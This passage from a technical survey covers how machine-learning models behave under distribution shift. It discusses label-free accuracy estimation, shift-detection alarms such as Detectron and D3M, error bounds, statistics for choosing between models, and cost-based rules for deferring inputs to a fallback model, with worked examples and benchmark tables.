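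The method can also show when its estimates may be unreliable, because when accuracies do not follow a line, agreements usually don't either. Neither followed a line on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

Agreement is informative only if the models make different mistakes. Separate networks trained from scratch usually do, but finetuned copies of the same foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) may not, because finetuning is often brief and may leave most of the model's behavior unchanged. Saxena and colleagues tried three ways of making copies differ: starting the last layer from different random values, shuffling the order of the training data, and training on different subsets. Only the random last layers reliably made agreement follow the same line as accuracy. With the other two methods, the copies agreed too often on new data, which makes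 accuracy look higher than it is. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random last layers and by 36% to 37% with the other two methods.

For language tasks, mixing copies of different foundation models also worked. With models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, the estimates for questions about Amazon reviews were off by 3.6%, compared with 24% for thresholded confidence. For ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet, thresholded confidence was more accurate, with an error of 3.0% against 8.4%. These comparisons leave out datasets on which agreement did not closely follow a line. The approach failed for foundation models used without finetuning.

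### Testing the estimators on 29 datasets

Most papers in this field test their methods on a few datasets, often artificially corrupted ones. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it ranked the models by estimated performance and by true accuracy, then computed the correlation between the rankings. This tests whether a method ranks better models above worse ones, but does not measure how many points an estimate is off by.

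The table gives results for three methods and the number of methods, out of ten, with a correlation above 0.7.

| Dataset | What changed | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Data collection | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
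| TinyImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Camelyon17 | Data collection | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Demographics | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Demographics | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that most methods do well on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. More than half of the methods exceeded 0.7 on only four of the 29 datasets. But nearly every method worked on the natural shift in NICO++, and few worked on the artificial one in TinyImageNet-C. The best methods, thresholded confidence and agreement, still exceeded 0.7 on 16 of the 25 natural datasets each. Difference of confidences did so on only three, probably in part because the scoring used only the change in confidence. Two models whose confidence falls equally get the same score even if one was far more accurate to begin with.

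The worst results came from datasets where a model can rely on a misleading cue. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models learn to confidently label blond men as not blond. Neither confidence nor agreement between models reveals the error, because every model has learned the same shortcut. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, estimated accuracy was negatively correlated with actual accuracy. This is worse than no information, because an operator who trusted the estimates would tend to pick the weaker models.

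### A cautious bound instead of an estimate

An operator deciding whether to keep a model in use may prefer an estimate that is rarely too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive an upper limit on the error rate. They start from a quantity that compares two labelling functions h and h′:

Δ(h, h′) = (disagreement on new data) − (disagreement on old data)

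If h is the deployed model and h′ gives the correct labels, disagreement is simply error, so the error on new data equals the error on old data plus Δ. The correct labels for the new data are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, called a critic, to agree with the model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic is a linear classifier that takes the model's features or logits as input. The limit is

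error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ(model, critic) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

where n and m are the numbers of old and new inputs, and δ is the accepted chance that sampling error breaks the limit. If the model's error on old data is 10% and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 27% of new ones, the first two terms add up to 35%. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4%, so accuracy on the new data should be at least 61.6%.

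The limit depends on one assumption, that the correct labels do not produce a larger Δ than the critic does. This is plausible because the critic is chosen to make Δ as large as possible, while the correct labels are not. The assumption fails if the meaning of the labels changes. For example, if the pictures stay the same but "cat" and "dog" swap meanings, the critic can't disagree with the model more on the new pictures than on the old ones, so the limit stays near 10% while the true error is 90%. The assumption can also fail after domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of old and new data similar, so the critic has trouble disagreeing more on the new data than on the old.

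Rosenfeld and Garg tested the limit on 11 image datasets. With the logits as the critic's input, the limit held for 99% of the shifts without domain-adversarial training and 75% with it. Thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy on 71% of the shifts without such training. However, the limit was 15 points from the true accuracy on average, compared with 7 for thresholded confidence. Using all the features as the critic's input made the limit hold every time but widened the gap to 28 points.

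### Alarms for harmful shifts

Some monitors don't estimate accuracy and raise an alarm only when a shift seems likely to lower it. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, bases a statistical test on the idea of a critic. It finetunes new models to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. Doing both is hard if the new inputs resemble the training data, so Detectron raises an alarm when the new models disagree with the deployed one more often than they do on an unshifted batch. Each run requires the training data and further training, which may be impractical on a small device or where privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

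Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both requirements with D3M, a monitor described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. The last layer of its network gives each logit a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single number. D3M samples from these curves to produce many alternative sets of labels for a batch, then records the largest share of inputs on which any set differs from the model's own labels. Before deployment, engineers repeat this on many random batches of unshifted data and set the threshold at, for example, the 90th percentile of the results. After deployment, a batch triggers an alarm if its largest disagreement exceeds the threshold. With the 90th percentile, about 10% of unshifted batches trigger false alarms.

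Nguyen and colleagues compared the monitors on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart disease data from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10) and Camelyon17. The table shows the share of batches each method flagged, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
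| D3M | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 |
| Classifier telling old from new | 0.15 / 0.51 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Test on the model's outputs | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.38 / 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the last two methods flagged barely more than the 10% of batches they would flag by chance. The new photographs look much like the old ones, and only the methods based on disagreement or an ensemble detected that they were harder to classify. But on the heart disease data, an ordinary classifier test with 50 inputs beat every other method. D3M's results on that data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at 50 inputs, and the method needs careful tuning.

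Nguyen and colleagues tested whether alarms stay silent when a shift is harmless, which the table can't show. They used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised fewer false alarms on data from those years than the other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, accuracy fell and every method raised the alarm.

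D3M's theoretical guarantee covers only an idealised version with two classes and an unchanged relation between input and label. It limits false alarms only for shifts that do not increase disagreement among models that fit the training data well. But a shift can increase disagreement without making the deployed model less accurate, if that model is one of those that are right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which rising disagreement would imply rising error, but no real shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs, but the share of inputs on which two fixed models disagree can't change by more than that distance. The main evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts is therefore the hospital experiment.

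### Tracking errors as labels arrive

If labels do arrive, a monitor can track the error rate directly. One that Podkopaev and Ramdas described in 2021 computes an upper confidence limit on the model's error before deployment, then updates a lower confidence limit on the error in use as each label comes in. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance set by the operator. The limits hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed level.

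The betting method used for divergence tests can provide the lower limit. Suppose the operator will accept an error rate of up to 15% and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The alarm threshold is then a capital of 20. Each error multiplies the capital by 1.85 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.85, so the average factor is 1 when the error rate is 15%. If the true error rate rises to 25%, the capital reaches 20 after about 95 labelled inputs.

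Nguyen and colleagues point out that this approach needs the true labels, and that any delay in the labels delays the alarm equally. In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues proposed a version that works without labels. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors and apply the sequential test to those predictions. The limit on false alarms then applies to the real errors only if the second model stays reliable on the shifted data. If both models learned the same misleading cue, the second may predict no error on the inputs the first gets wrong.

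### Separating population changes from data faults

The methods so far assume that the new inputs are recorded accurately, but in a working system some of the change may come from the software that prepares the data. A music streaming service might see its users' recorded activity fall because people are listening less, and more of them really are about to cancel. But if the activity fell because a faulty database join filled the column with zeros, the model will wrongly predict that more users are about to cancel.

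*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that mistaking a data error for a real change in behaviour, or the reverse, makes performance estimates less accurate. Importance weighting, a standard method for covariate shift, gives more weight to labelled examples of kinds that have become more common. When users of the streaming service really had become less active, its estimate of the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01. When a failed join only made them appear less active, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. A method based on optimal transport, which assumes that recorded values have moved but outcomes have not, was off by 0.05 for the failed join and 0.41 for the real change in behaviour.

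Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old data whose labels are known. The engineer first checks the system's logs for faults, such as a join that failed for 50% of new rows, and damages the same share of old rows in the same way. The engineer then weights the old rows so that the columns unaffected by the fault have the same distribution as in the new data, runs the model on these rows, and scores it against the old labels. Repeating the test without the damage estimates how much a repair would improve the score.

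The two changes have to be combined, as a small example shows. A model is correct for 92% of active users and 72% of inactive ones, and a fault lowers these figures to 80% and 70%. If the share of active users falls from 75% to 50% at the same time, accuracy drops from 87% to 75%. Reproducing only the population change would give 82%, and reproducing only the fault would give 77.5%. Repairing the fault would now raise accuracy by 7 points, but a test on the old population would show a gain of 9.5 points.

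Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets and three further cases, adding simulated faults to data with real population changes. When values went missing in the streaming data, the estimated accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the most accurate, though not for every measure. Most of the experiments generously assumed that the engineers had already identified each fault. With four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as more faults went unnoticed, but on average they still beat importance weighting if the engineers had found at least one.

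In a twelve-week simulation with the streaming data and five simulated faults, labels arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. The faulty mapping of payment types mattered more. In week 9, the method correctly identified a change in currency units as the fault most worth repairing, while a test on the old population suggested that fixing it would do slight harm. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, which occurred even without the simulated faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of users who cancelled.

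## When a cheap data statistic predicts which model will fail

The methods in the last section run a model on the new data and use its outputs, so each model gets its own estimate. A divergence statistic such as total variation, or a diversity statistic such as the Vendi score, depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model. An operator can compute it before running any model, but can use it to choose between models only if their errors vary with it differently and the operator already knows how.

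### Two models and one number

Let a(x) be the probability that model A is wrong on input x, given the relation between input and label that holds in use, and let b(x) be the same for model B. The difference in their expected error on the new data is

err_A(Q) − err_B(Q) = E_Q[a(x) − b(x)] = Σ Q(g) (a_g − b_g)

The last expression groups inputs by kind. Q(g) is the share of new inputs of kind g, and a_g and b_g are the two models' error rates on that kind. If A is the primary model and B the fallback, it gives the average gain from sending the whole batch to B. The operator can estimate the shares from unlabelled data but needs labelled data for the error rates. If one model has the lower error rate on every kind of input, it also has the lower overall error rate for every mixture, so the operator needs no statistic to choose between them.

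Suppose A is wrong on 4% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and B on 10% and 25%. If a share u of the batch is unfamiliar,

err_A = 0.04 + 0.46u and err_B = 0.10 + 0.15u

The two models have equal error rates when u = 0.06/0.31, or about 19%. A is better below that share, and B is better above it. At u = 30%, A's error rate is 17.8% and B's is 14.5%. If the training data contained no unfamiliar inputs and the familiar ones keep their old proportions, u is exactly the total variation distance between the old and new data, so switching to B when the distance exceeds 0.19 picks the better model. If B were instead wrong on 10% of familiar inputs and 56% of unfamiliar ones, the two models' error rates would never be equal, and the distance would not help choose between them.

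The rule can pick the wrong model when the proportions of familiar inputs change. The all-cat batch from the section on diversity is at a distance of 0.5 from its training data, so the rule would switch to B and raise the error rate from 4% to 10%. The rule can also pick the wrong model under pure concept shift, which leaves every divergence between old and new inputs at zero. If A relied on a cue that has reversed, its error rate could jump to 60% while B's stays at 10%, and the rule would still choose A.

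Even when the inputs change, a statistic can have the same value in two situations where different models do better. The clinic from earlier sections could use a model that always answers "no flu" or one that answers "flu" whenever the patient has a fever. The table shows their error rates.

| Situation | Patients with a fever | Always "no flu" | "Flu" if fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 14% | 5% | 10% |
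| Epidemic (label shift) | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| More patients with a fever (covariate shift) | 34% | 11% | 23% |

A clinic that knows it faces an epidemic can work out the share of patients with flu from the share with a fever, and should switch models once more than 18% have a fever. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) studies this kind of problem, in which an engineer knows the shift is label shift and chooses a classifier for each unlabelled batch.

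If the operator knows the shift is covariate shift, importance weighting can estimate each model's error from old labelled examples by giving each example the weight Q(x)/P(x). When this ratio is known, *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) shows how to resample old data by it and apply ordinary statistical tests, including tests for choosing a model. Usually the ratio has to be estimated, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compares ways to choose a model trained on photographs for use on sketches, clip art and paintings. A density-ratio method scored 4.6, 49.3 and 34.7 (lower is better), while picking the model with the best accuracy on old photographs scored 0.5, 4.5 and 1.3. Photographs and paintings may overlap too little for the weights to be reliable.

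### Why an error bound does not rank models

The best-known formula connecting divergence with error comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier h in a class H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d̂ + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The first term is the classifier's error on old data. The second is a divergence that depends on the class H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of inputs, and that fraction can change between the old data and the new. The largest change for any pair is ½d̂, which can be estimated from unlabelled samples. This divergence excludes differences between the datasets that could not affect any classifier in H, so it is never larger than one based on total variation.

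The third term allows for sampling error. In it, m is the number of unlabelled inputs in each sample, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. With v = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.57, so the bound barely limits the error on the new data. With a million inputs in each sample, the term falls to 0.07. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of old and new error that any single classifier in H can achieve. Computing it requires labels for the new data. Ben-David and colleagues assume it is small, because otherwise no classifier in the class does well on both datasets.

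For two models from the same class, the last three terms are identical. The bounds for A and B in the crossing example would therefore always differ by 6 points in A's favour, whatever the shift. Models from different classes do get different terms, but upper limits still don't rank them. A could have a limit of 60% and a true error of 10% while B has a limit of 40% and a true error of 30%. (Rosenfeld and Garg's limit, from the last section, does vary from model to model, because its critic is trained against one particular model.)

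A classifier can also fail on almost every new input when the divergence is small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a case in which old and new inputs alternate along a line, with every old input labelled 0 and every new one labelled 1. With 50 of each, any stretch of the line contains at most one more input of one kind than of the other, so for classifiers that split the line at a threshold, ½d̂ is only 0.02. Yet a threshold that makes no errors on the old inputs gets at least 49 of the 50 new ones wrong. If the new inputs were all labelled 0 instead, the divergence would be the same, but a classifier that always answers 0 would make no errors. Only λ differs, at nearly 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

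The same paper shows that no statistic of the available data can always identify the better of two models, one trained on the old data as it stands and the other on old data reweighted to resemble the new inputs. Some pairs of tasks look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the model in one and badly damages it in the other.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, split distribution shift into two parts, each of which seems to favour different training methods. They consider features z that don't determine the label, such as the background of a photograph. With p for the old data and q for the new,

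D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Diversity shift, D_div, measures how much of the data has feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets (the set S). Correlation shift, D_cor, measures how much the labels change for feature values that occur in both (the set T). Both measures range from 0 to 1. Suppose red and green digits are equally common in both datasets, but the share of red digits with a given label rises from 10% to 90% and the share of green ones falls from 90% to 10%. The diversity shift is then 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8.

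To estimate both, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which dataset a labelled example came from, then compare the distributions of the network's features. This requires labels from both datasets, so an operator cannot compute correlation shift on unlabelled inputs. The usual substitutes hardly respond to it. On images of coloured digits, MMD was 0.00 when nothing had changed, 0.01 when the link between colour and label had reversed, and 1.00 when the new digits had a colour absent from the old ones.

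Ye and colleagues then compared 15 training methods designed for shifted data with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training and lost a point for each where it was below. The table shows ordinary training and every method that beat it on either group of datasets.

| Training method | Score under diversity shift (4 datasets) | Score under correlation shift (3 datasets) | Accuracy on coloured digits |
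|---|---|---|---|
| RSC (hides the features the model relies on most) | +2 | −1 | 28.6% |
| MMD (makes features similar across training sources) | +2 | −1 | 50.7% |
| SagNet (reduces reliance on image style) | +1 | −2 | 30.5% |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 29.9% |
| VREx (evens out the loss across training sources) | −1 | +1 | 56.3% |
| GroupDRO (minimises the loss on the worst group) | −1 | +1 | 32.5% |

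No method beat ordinary training on both groups, which is the pattern that crossing error curves would produce. However, the evidence is limited. VREx and GroupDRO scored positively only because of the coloured digits, an artificial dataset, and were level with ordinary training on the two collections of photographs. MMD scored +2 under diversity shift even though its average accuracy there was lower than that of ordinary training (69.7% against 70.5%). Ye and colleagues treat the size of either shift as an indication of which methods are more likely to do well, and caution that it doesn't measure how hard a dataset is.

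Changed correlations also seem to explain many failures of the accuracy estimators in the last section. When Yu and colleagues ranked models within one class at a time on PACS, a set of images in several styles, five estimators had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with true accuracy. Subgroups formed this way lack the strong misleading link between attribute and label that made the estimators fail elsewhere.

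For diversity shift there is a theoretical link between a data statistic and a model's behaviour. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study prediction variance, which is how much the prediction for an input varies between training runs that differ only in their random choices. They derive

average variance on new data ≈ (n / 2c) (MMD² − β) + c′

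where n is the number of training inputs, c and c′ are the similarity of an old and a new input to itself, and β is the average squared similarity between different new inputs. The kernel for this MMD is the square of one derived from the network. The derivation assumes a network so wide that it behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard model of random functions. It also assumes that all training inputs have the same self-similarity and almost none with each other. Real training sets, which contain many similar images, strain the last assumption.

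The formula makes variance rise with MMD for a fixed set of new inputs. But a batch with a higher MMD doesn't necessarily have a higher variance, because β changes too. MMD² includes the similarity among the new inputs, which subtracting β removes. If a camera freezes on a familiar frame, the batch has a high MMD because its images are identical, but the variance on that frame is no higher than before.

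Ramé and colleagues use the result to explain when it helps to average the weights of several models. Approximately, an average of M models has an expected squared error of

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

where the covariance measures how similarly the models' predictions vary. Averaging reduces the variance but not the bias. The bias grows under correlation shift, and averaging duly failed on coloured digits. Since the covariance can't exceed the variance, the formula never favours a single model over the average. MMD may indicate how much averaging will help, but in this theory it never reverses the choice.

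### Conditions an operator can check

These results suggest five conditions under which a data statistic can choose between models.

- The operator knows what kind of shift has occurred. This knowledge has to come from outside the unlabelled data, for instance from a calendar, a small labelled sample or the system logs that Leest and colleagues check for faults.
- The statistic covers features that affect the models' errors, and affect them differently. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark of models that approximate physical simulations, warns that differences in the input parameters can misrepresent how hard a shift is. It therefore also measures divergence between the simulated outputs, which an operator wouldn't have before running the simulation.
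- Past shifts with labels resemble the new one. The new value of the statistic should at least lie within the range of past values, and the cause should be the same.
- The models' error curves cross within the range of shifts that occur. Engineers can check this by plotting each model's error against the statistic on past data. If one model is better throughout, they should always use it.
- The batch is large enough. In the crossing example, suppose 30% of inputs are unfamiliar and a perfect detector counts them. The rule picks the wrong model for about 11% of batches of 20 inputs, but only about 1% of batches of 100.

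Meeting all five doesn't guarantee success, so the rule still needs testing. Engineers can fit it to all but one past shift, then check whether it beats the best single model on the shift they held out. For anyone who keeps a simple model as the alternative, *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) warns that restricting a model helps only if the restriction matches the change that happens.

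### The conditions in recent studies

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, come closest to the crossing example. They train one predictor for each subset of the input variables and measure each predictor's error in many past environments, such as days or regions. They then fit a rule that uses summary statistics of an environment's inputs, such as means, standard deviations and correlations, to choose a predictor or a weighted average of several.

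The choice matters because some variables are useful only as stand-ins for an unmeasured cause. Suppose a health outcome depends on a patient's age and an unmeasured illness, and a laboratory test reflects the illness with some noise. In Zuo and Wang's simplest model, where each source of variation has variance 1, models trained on unshifted data have a mean squared error of 1.5 with the test and 2 without it. If the laboratory's equipment becomes noisier, the error with the test rises, and dropping the test becomes better once the added noise has a variance above 2. The operator can see this change as a rise in the variance of the test results.

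The results would spread out in the same way if the patients' illnesses became more varied. With an added variance of 4 from the equipment, the error is 2.5 with the test and 2 without it. With the same added variance from the illnesses, the error is 2.5 with the test and 6 without it. The distribution of age and test results is identical in both cases, so Zuo and Wang conclude that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. They add that for such a rule to work with linear models, any two changes that alter the input distribution in the same way must also affect the outcome in the same way.

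The first real test used hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each of 730 days as an environment and four weather variables as inputs. The selector's mean squared error was 33.78, about 4% lower than the best fixed predictor's 35.08. A model that used the same statistics to adjust all its coefficients reached 30.37. The weather summaries evidently contained useful information, but choosing among fixed predictors used only part of it.

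In the second test, on incomes in 51 US states and territories, the batches averaged 32,600 people, so sampling noise was not a problem. The selector still gained almost nothing (0.6140 against 0.6153 for the best fixed predictor), a small difference compared with the variation between groups of states. Alaska's simple summary statistics lay far outside the range of the training states. Using those statistics, the model with adjustable coefficients had an error of 24.11 there, compared with 0.89 for the selector and 0.78 for ordinary regression. A selector that can only use or average existing predictors limits the damage when its statistic takes an unfamiliar value.

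In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) choose a training method before training any model on the new task. They made hundreds of small datasets from celebrity photographs, each with a different mixture of shifts, and recorded how well five training methods performed on each. They then trained a selector to choose a method based on a few numbers, including the dataset's size and the strength of each kind of shift. The table shows the error on the group that each model classified least accurately, averaged over unseen tasks, for models built on features from the image network ResNet18.

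| Choice of method | Celebrity photographs | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Best single method in hindsight | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Learned selector | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task | 44.9% | 36.4% |

The selector achieved about 43% of the possible improvement over the best single method on the celebrity photographs, and 30% on a dataset it had not been trained on. A small decision tree did nearly as well, with readable rules. It tended to select ordinary training for mild shifts, and discarding examples from the larger groups for severe shifts in large datasets. However, the selector's inputs included the kind and strength of the shift. Computing these normally requires labels for the misleading attribute, such as whether a person wears lipstick, and assumes that all groups will be equally common in deployment. Jiang and Teney expect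 the selector to work only for shifts related to those it was trained on.

A selector with plenty of data can still fail if its features don't predict which model will be right. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors that choose, for each student, among five models that predict who will drop out of a course. Picking a correct model whenever there was one would have raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 points over the best single model. In the main experiment, every learned selector was about 74.8% accurate, compared with 76.2% for a single fixed model.

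On average, only 39% of the ten students most similar to a given student had the same best model as that student. Removing 28 measures of student behaviour from the selector's inputs made almost no difference, even though those measures help to predict dropout itself. Ten times as much training data didn't help either. The 9.7 points also overstate what was achievable. If two models are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is right 94% of the time, even when nothing predicts which one.

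*TrustMix* (2026) compares models with a fallback that gives the same prediction for every input. As inputs moved away from the training data, the models' loss rose while the fallback's stayed roughly flat. On several datasets the model eventually did worse than the fallback, but on ImageNet the two loss curves drew closer without crossing. A hard switch based on distance would have lowered performance there, although a mixture of the two predictions did better than either alone.

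*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) tests a similar switch for models that predict the effects of altering genes, with a simple additive model as the fallback. In one set of results, the two weakest models had errors of 0.0500 and 0.0512. Sending inputs far from the training data to the fallback cut these to 0.0203 and 0.0215, but using the fallback for every input gave a lower error of 0.0190. Routing reduced the strongest model's error only from 0.0187 to 0.0185, so the distance statistic added very little even when the model and the fallback were closely matched.

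Running every candidate on the new data can give a more useful ranking. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a different hospital, without labels from that hospital. The rank correlation with their true performance was as high as 0.943, which for six models means one neighbouring pair was out of order. But the method uses each model's own embeddings of the images, so every candidate has to process the new X-rays once.

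## Deciding when to send an input to the fallback

A router has to compare the primary model and the fallback on each input, usually without the correct label or the fallback's answer. The ideal rule is short, and most practical rules try to approximate it with the information available.

### The ideal rule

As in the last section, a(x) and b(x) are the chances that the primary model and the fallback are wrong on input x. Let c be the cost of switching, such as computation, delay or a person's time, measured so that one error costs 1. Keeping the input costs a(x) on average, and handing it over costs b(x) + c. The router can choose separately for every input, so the total is lowest if it always takes the cheaper option:

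defer if a(x) − b(x) > c

The left side is the gain G(x) from the first section. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule is optimal for classifiers. If some errors are more serious than others, expected losses replace the error probabilities. If the fallback has a fixed capacity, such as a person who can check only 5% of inputs, the operator can raise c until only that share qualifies. The harm from a wrong decision equals the distance between a(x) − b(x) and c, so it is small for borderline inputs.

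Chow's reject rule, published in 1970, is the special case in which the fallback is always right, or in which abstaining has a fixed cost. Then b(x) is zero, and the rule becomes

reject if 1 − max over y of P(y | x) > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two classes and a cost of 0.2 for abstaining. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains. Some operators would rather set the share of inputs to answer or a maximum error rate among the answers. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that these operators should still reject the inputs with the highest expected loss, and that only the threshold changes.

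*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a classifier that is overconfident only about cats needs a stricter threshold for cats.

The ideal rule does not use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. If the router has only such a score, its best rule is to defer when the average of a(x) − b(x) over inputs with that score exceeds c. A high score is therefore a reason to defer only if the fallback does better on high-scoring inputs.

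### Counting the errors that routing adds

Routing changes the answers to deferred inputs and no others, so

change in overall error rate = deferral rate × (fallback's error rate on deferred inputs − primary model's error rate on the same inputs)

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) uses this identity to compare safety routers with the best single model. The identity holds exactly for any router, so an operator can audit one by running both models on a labelled sample of the deferred inputs.

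Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 0.5% of them are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. The primary model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The fallback is wrong on 12% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. It makes half as many errors as the primary model on the unfamiliar inputs it is meant for, and the detector is better than most of those in earlier sections.

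| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 9,950 | 50 |
| Sent to the fallback | 497.5 | 47.5 |
| Primary model's errors on those sent | 24.9 | 28.5 |
| Fallback's errors on those sent | 59.7 | 14.3 |
| Change in errors | +34.8 | −14.3 |

Routing adds about 21 errors, raising the total from about 528 to 548. In the identity, the deferral rate is 5.45%, and the error rates on deferred inputs are 13.6% for the fallback and 9.8% for the primary model. Even a perfect detector would prevent only 15 errors, because only 50 inputs are unfamiliar.

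If u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, routing breaks even when

u / (1 − u) = (false alarm rate × harm per false alarm) / (detection rate × benefit per detection)

Here the right side is (0.05 × 0.07) / (0.95 × 0.30), so the router breaks even when about 1.2% of inputs are unfamiliar. At the actual 0.5%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 2% to break even. If a shift raised the unfamiliar share to 10%, the same router would prevent about 250 errors. Because a router can do harm in an ordinary week but help during a shift, an operator could leave it off until a batch test raises an alarm. Any other downside of switching raises the break-even point.

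The calculation assumes that both models have their average error rates on the inputs the detector flags. This assumption matters most for false alarms. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that standard OOD detectors tend to reject familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. If the primary model were wrong on more than 9.1% of the false alarms and the fallback were still wrong on 12%, routing would reduce errors even if only 0.5% of inputs were unfamiliar. But familiar inputs that are hard for the primary model may also be hard for the fallback, so the operator has to measure both models' error rates on false alarms.

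### Before or after the first answer

A system can choose a model before either one runs, or it can run the primary model first and use its answer to decide whether to send the input to the fallback. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) calls the first approach routing and the second cascading. A cascade has more information for the decision, since it can use the primary model's answer and confidence as well as the input. But it runs the primary model on every input, and each deferred input has to wait for both models.

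If the primary model costs 1 per input, the fallback costs 2.7 and the system defers 20% of inputs, a cascade costs 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54 per input. A router that made the same choices before running either model would cost 0.8 + 0.54 = 1.34, plus its own running cost. Both are cheaper than using the fallback for everything, which costs 2.7. With these costs, a cascade loses that advantage if it keeps fewer than 37% (1/2.7) of the primary model's answers.

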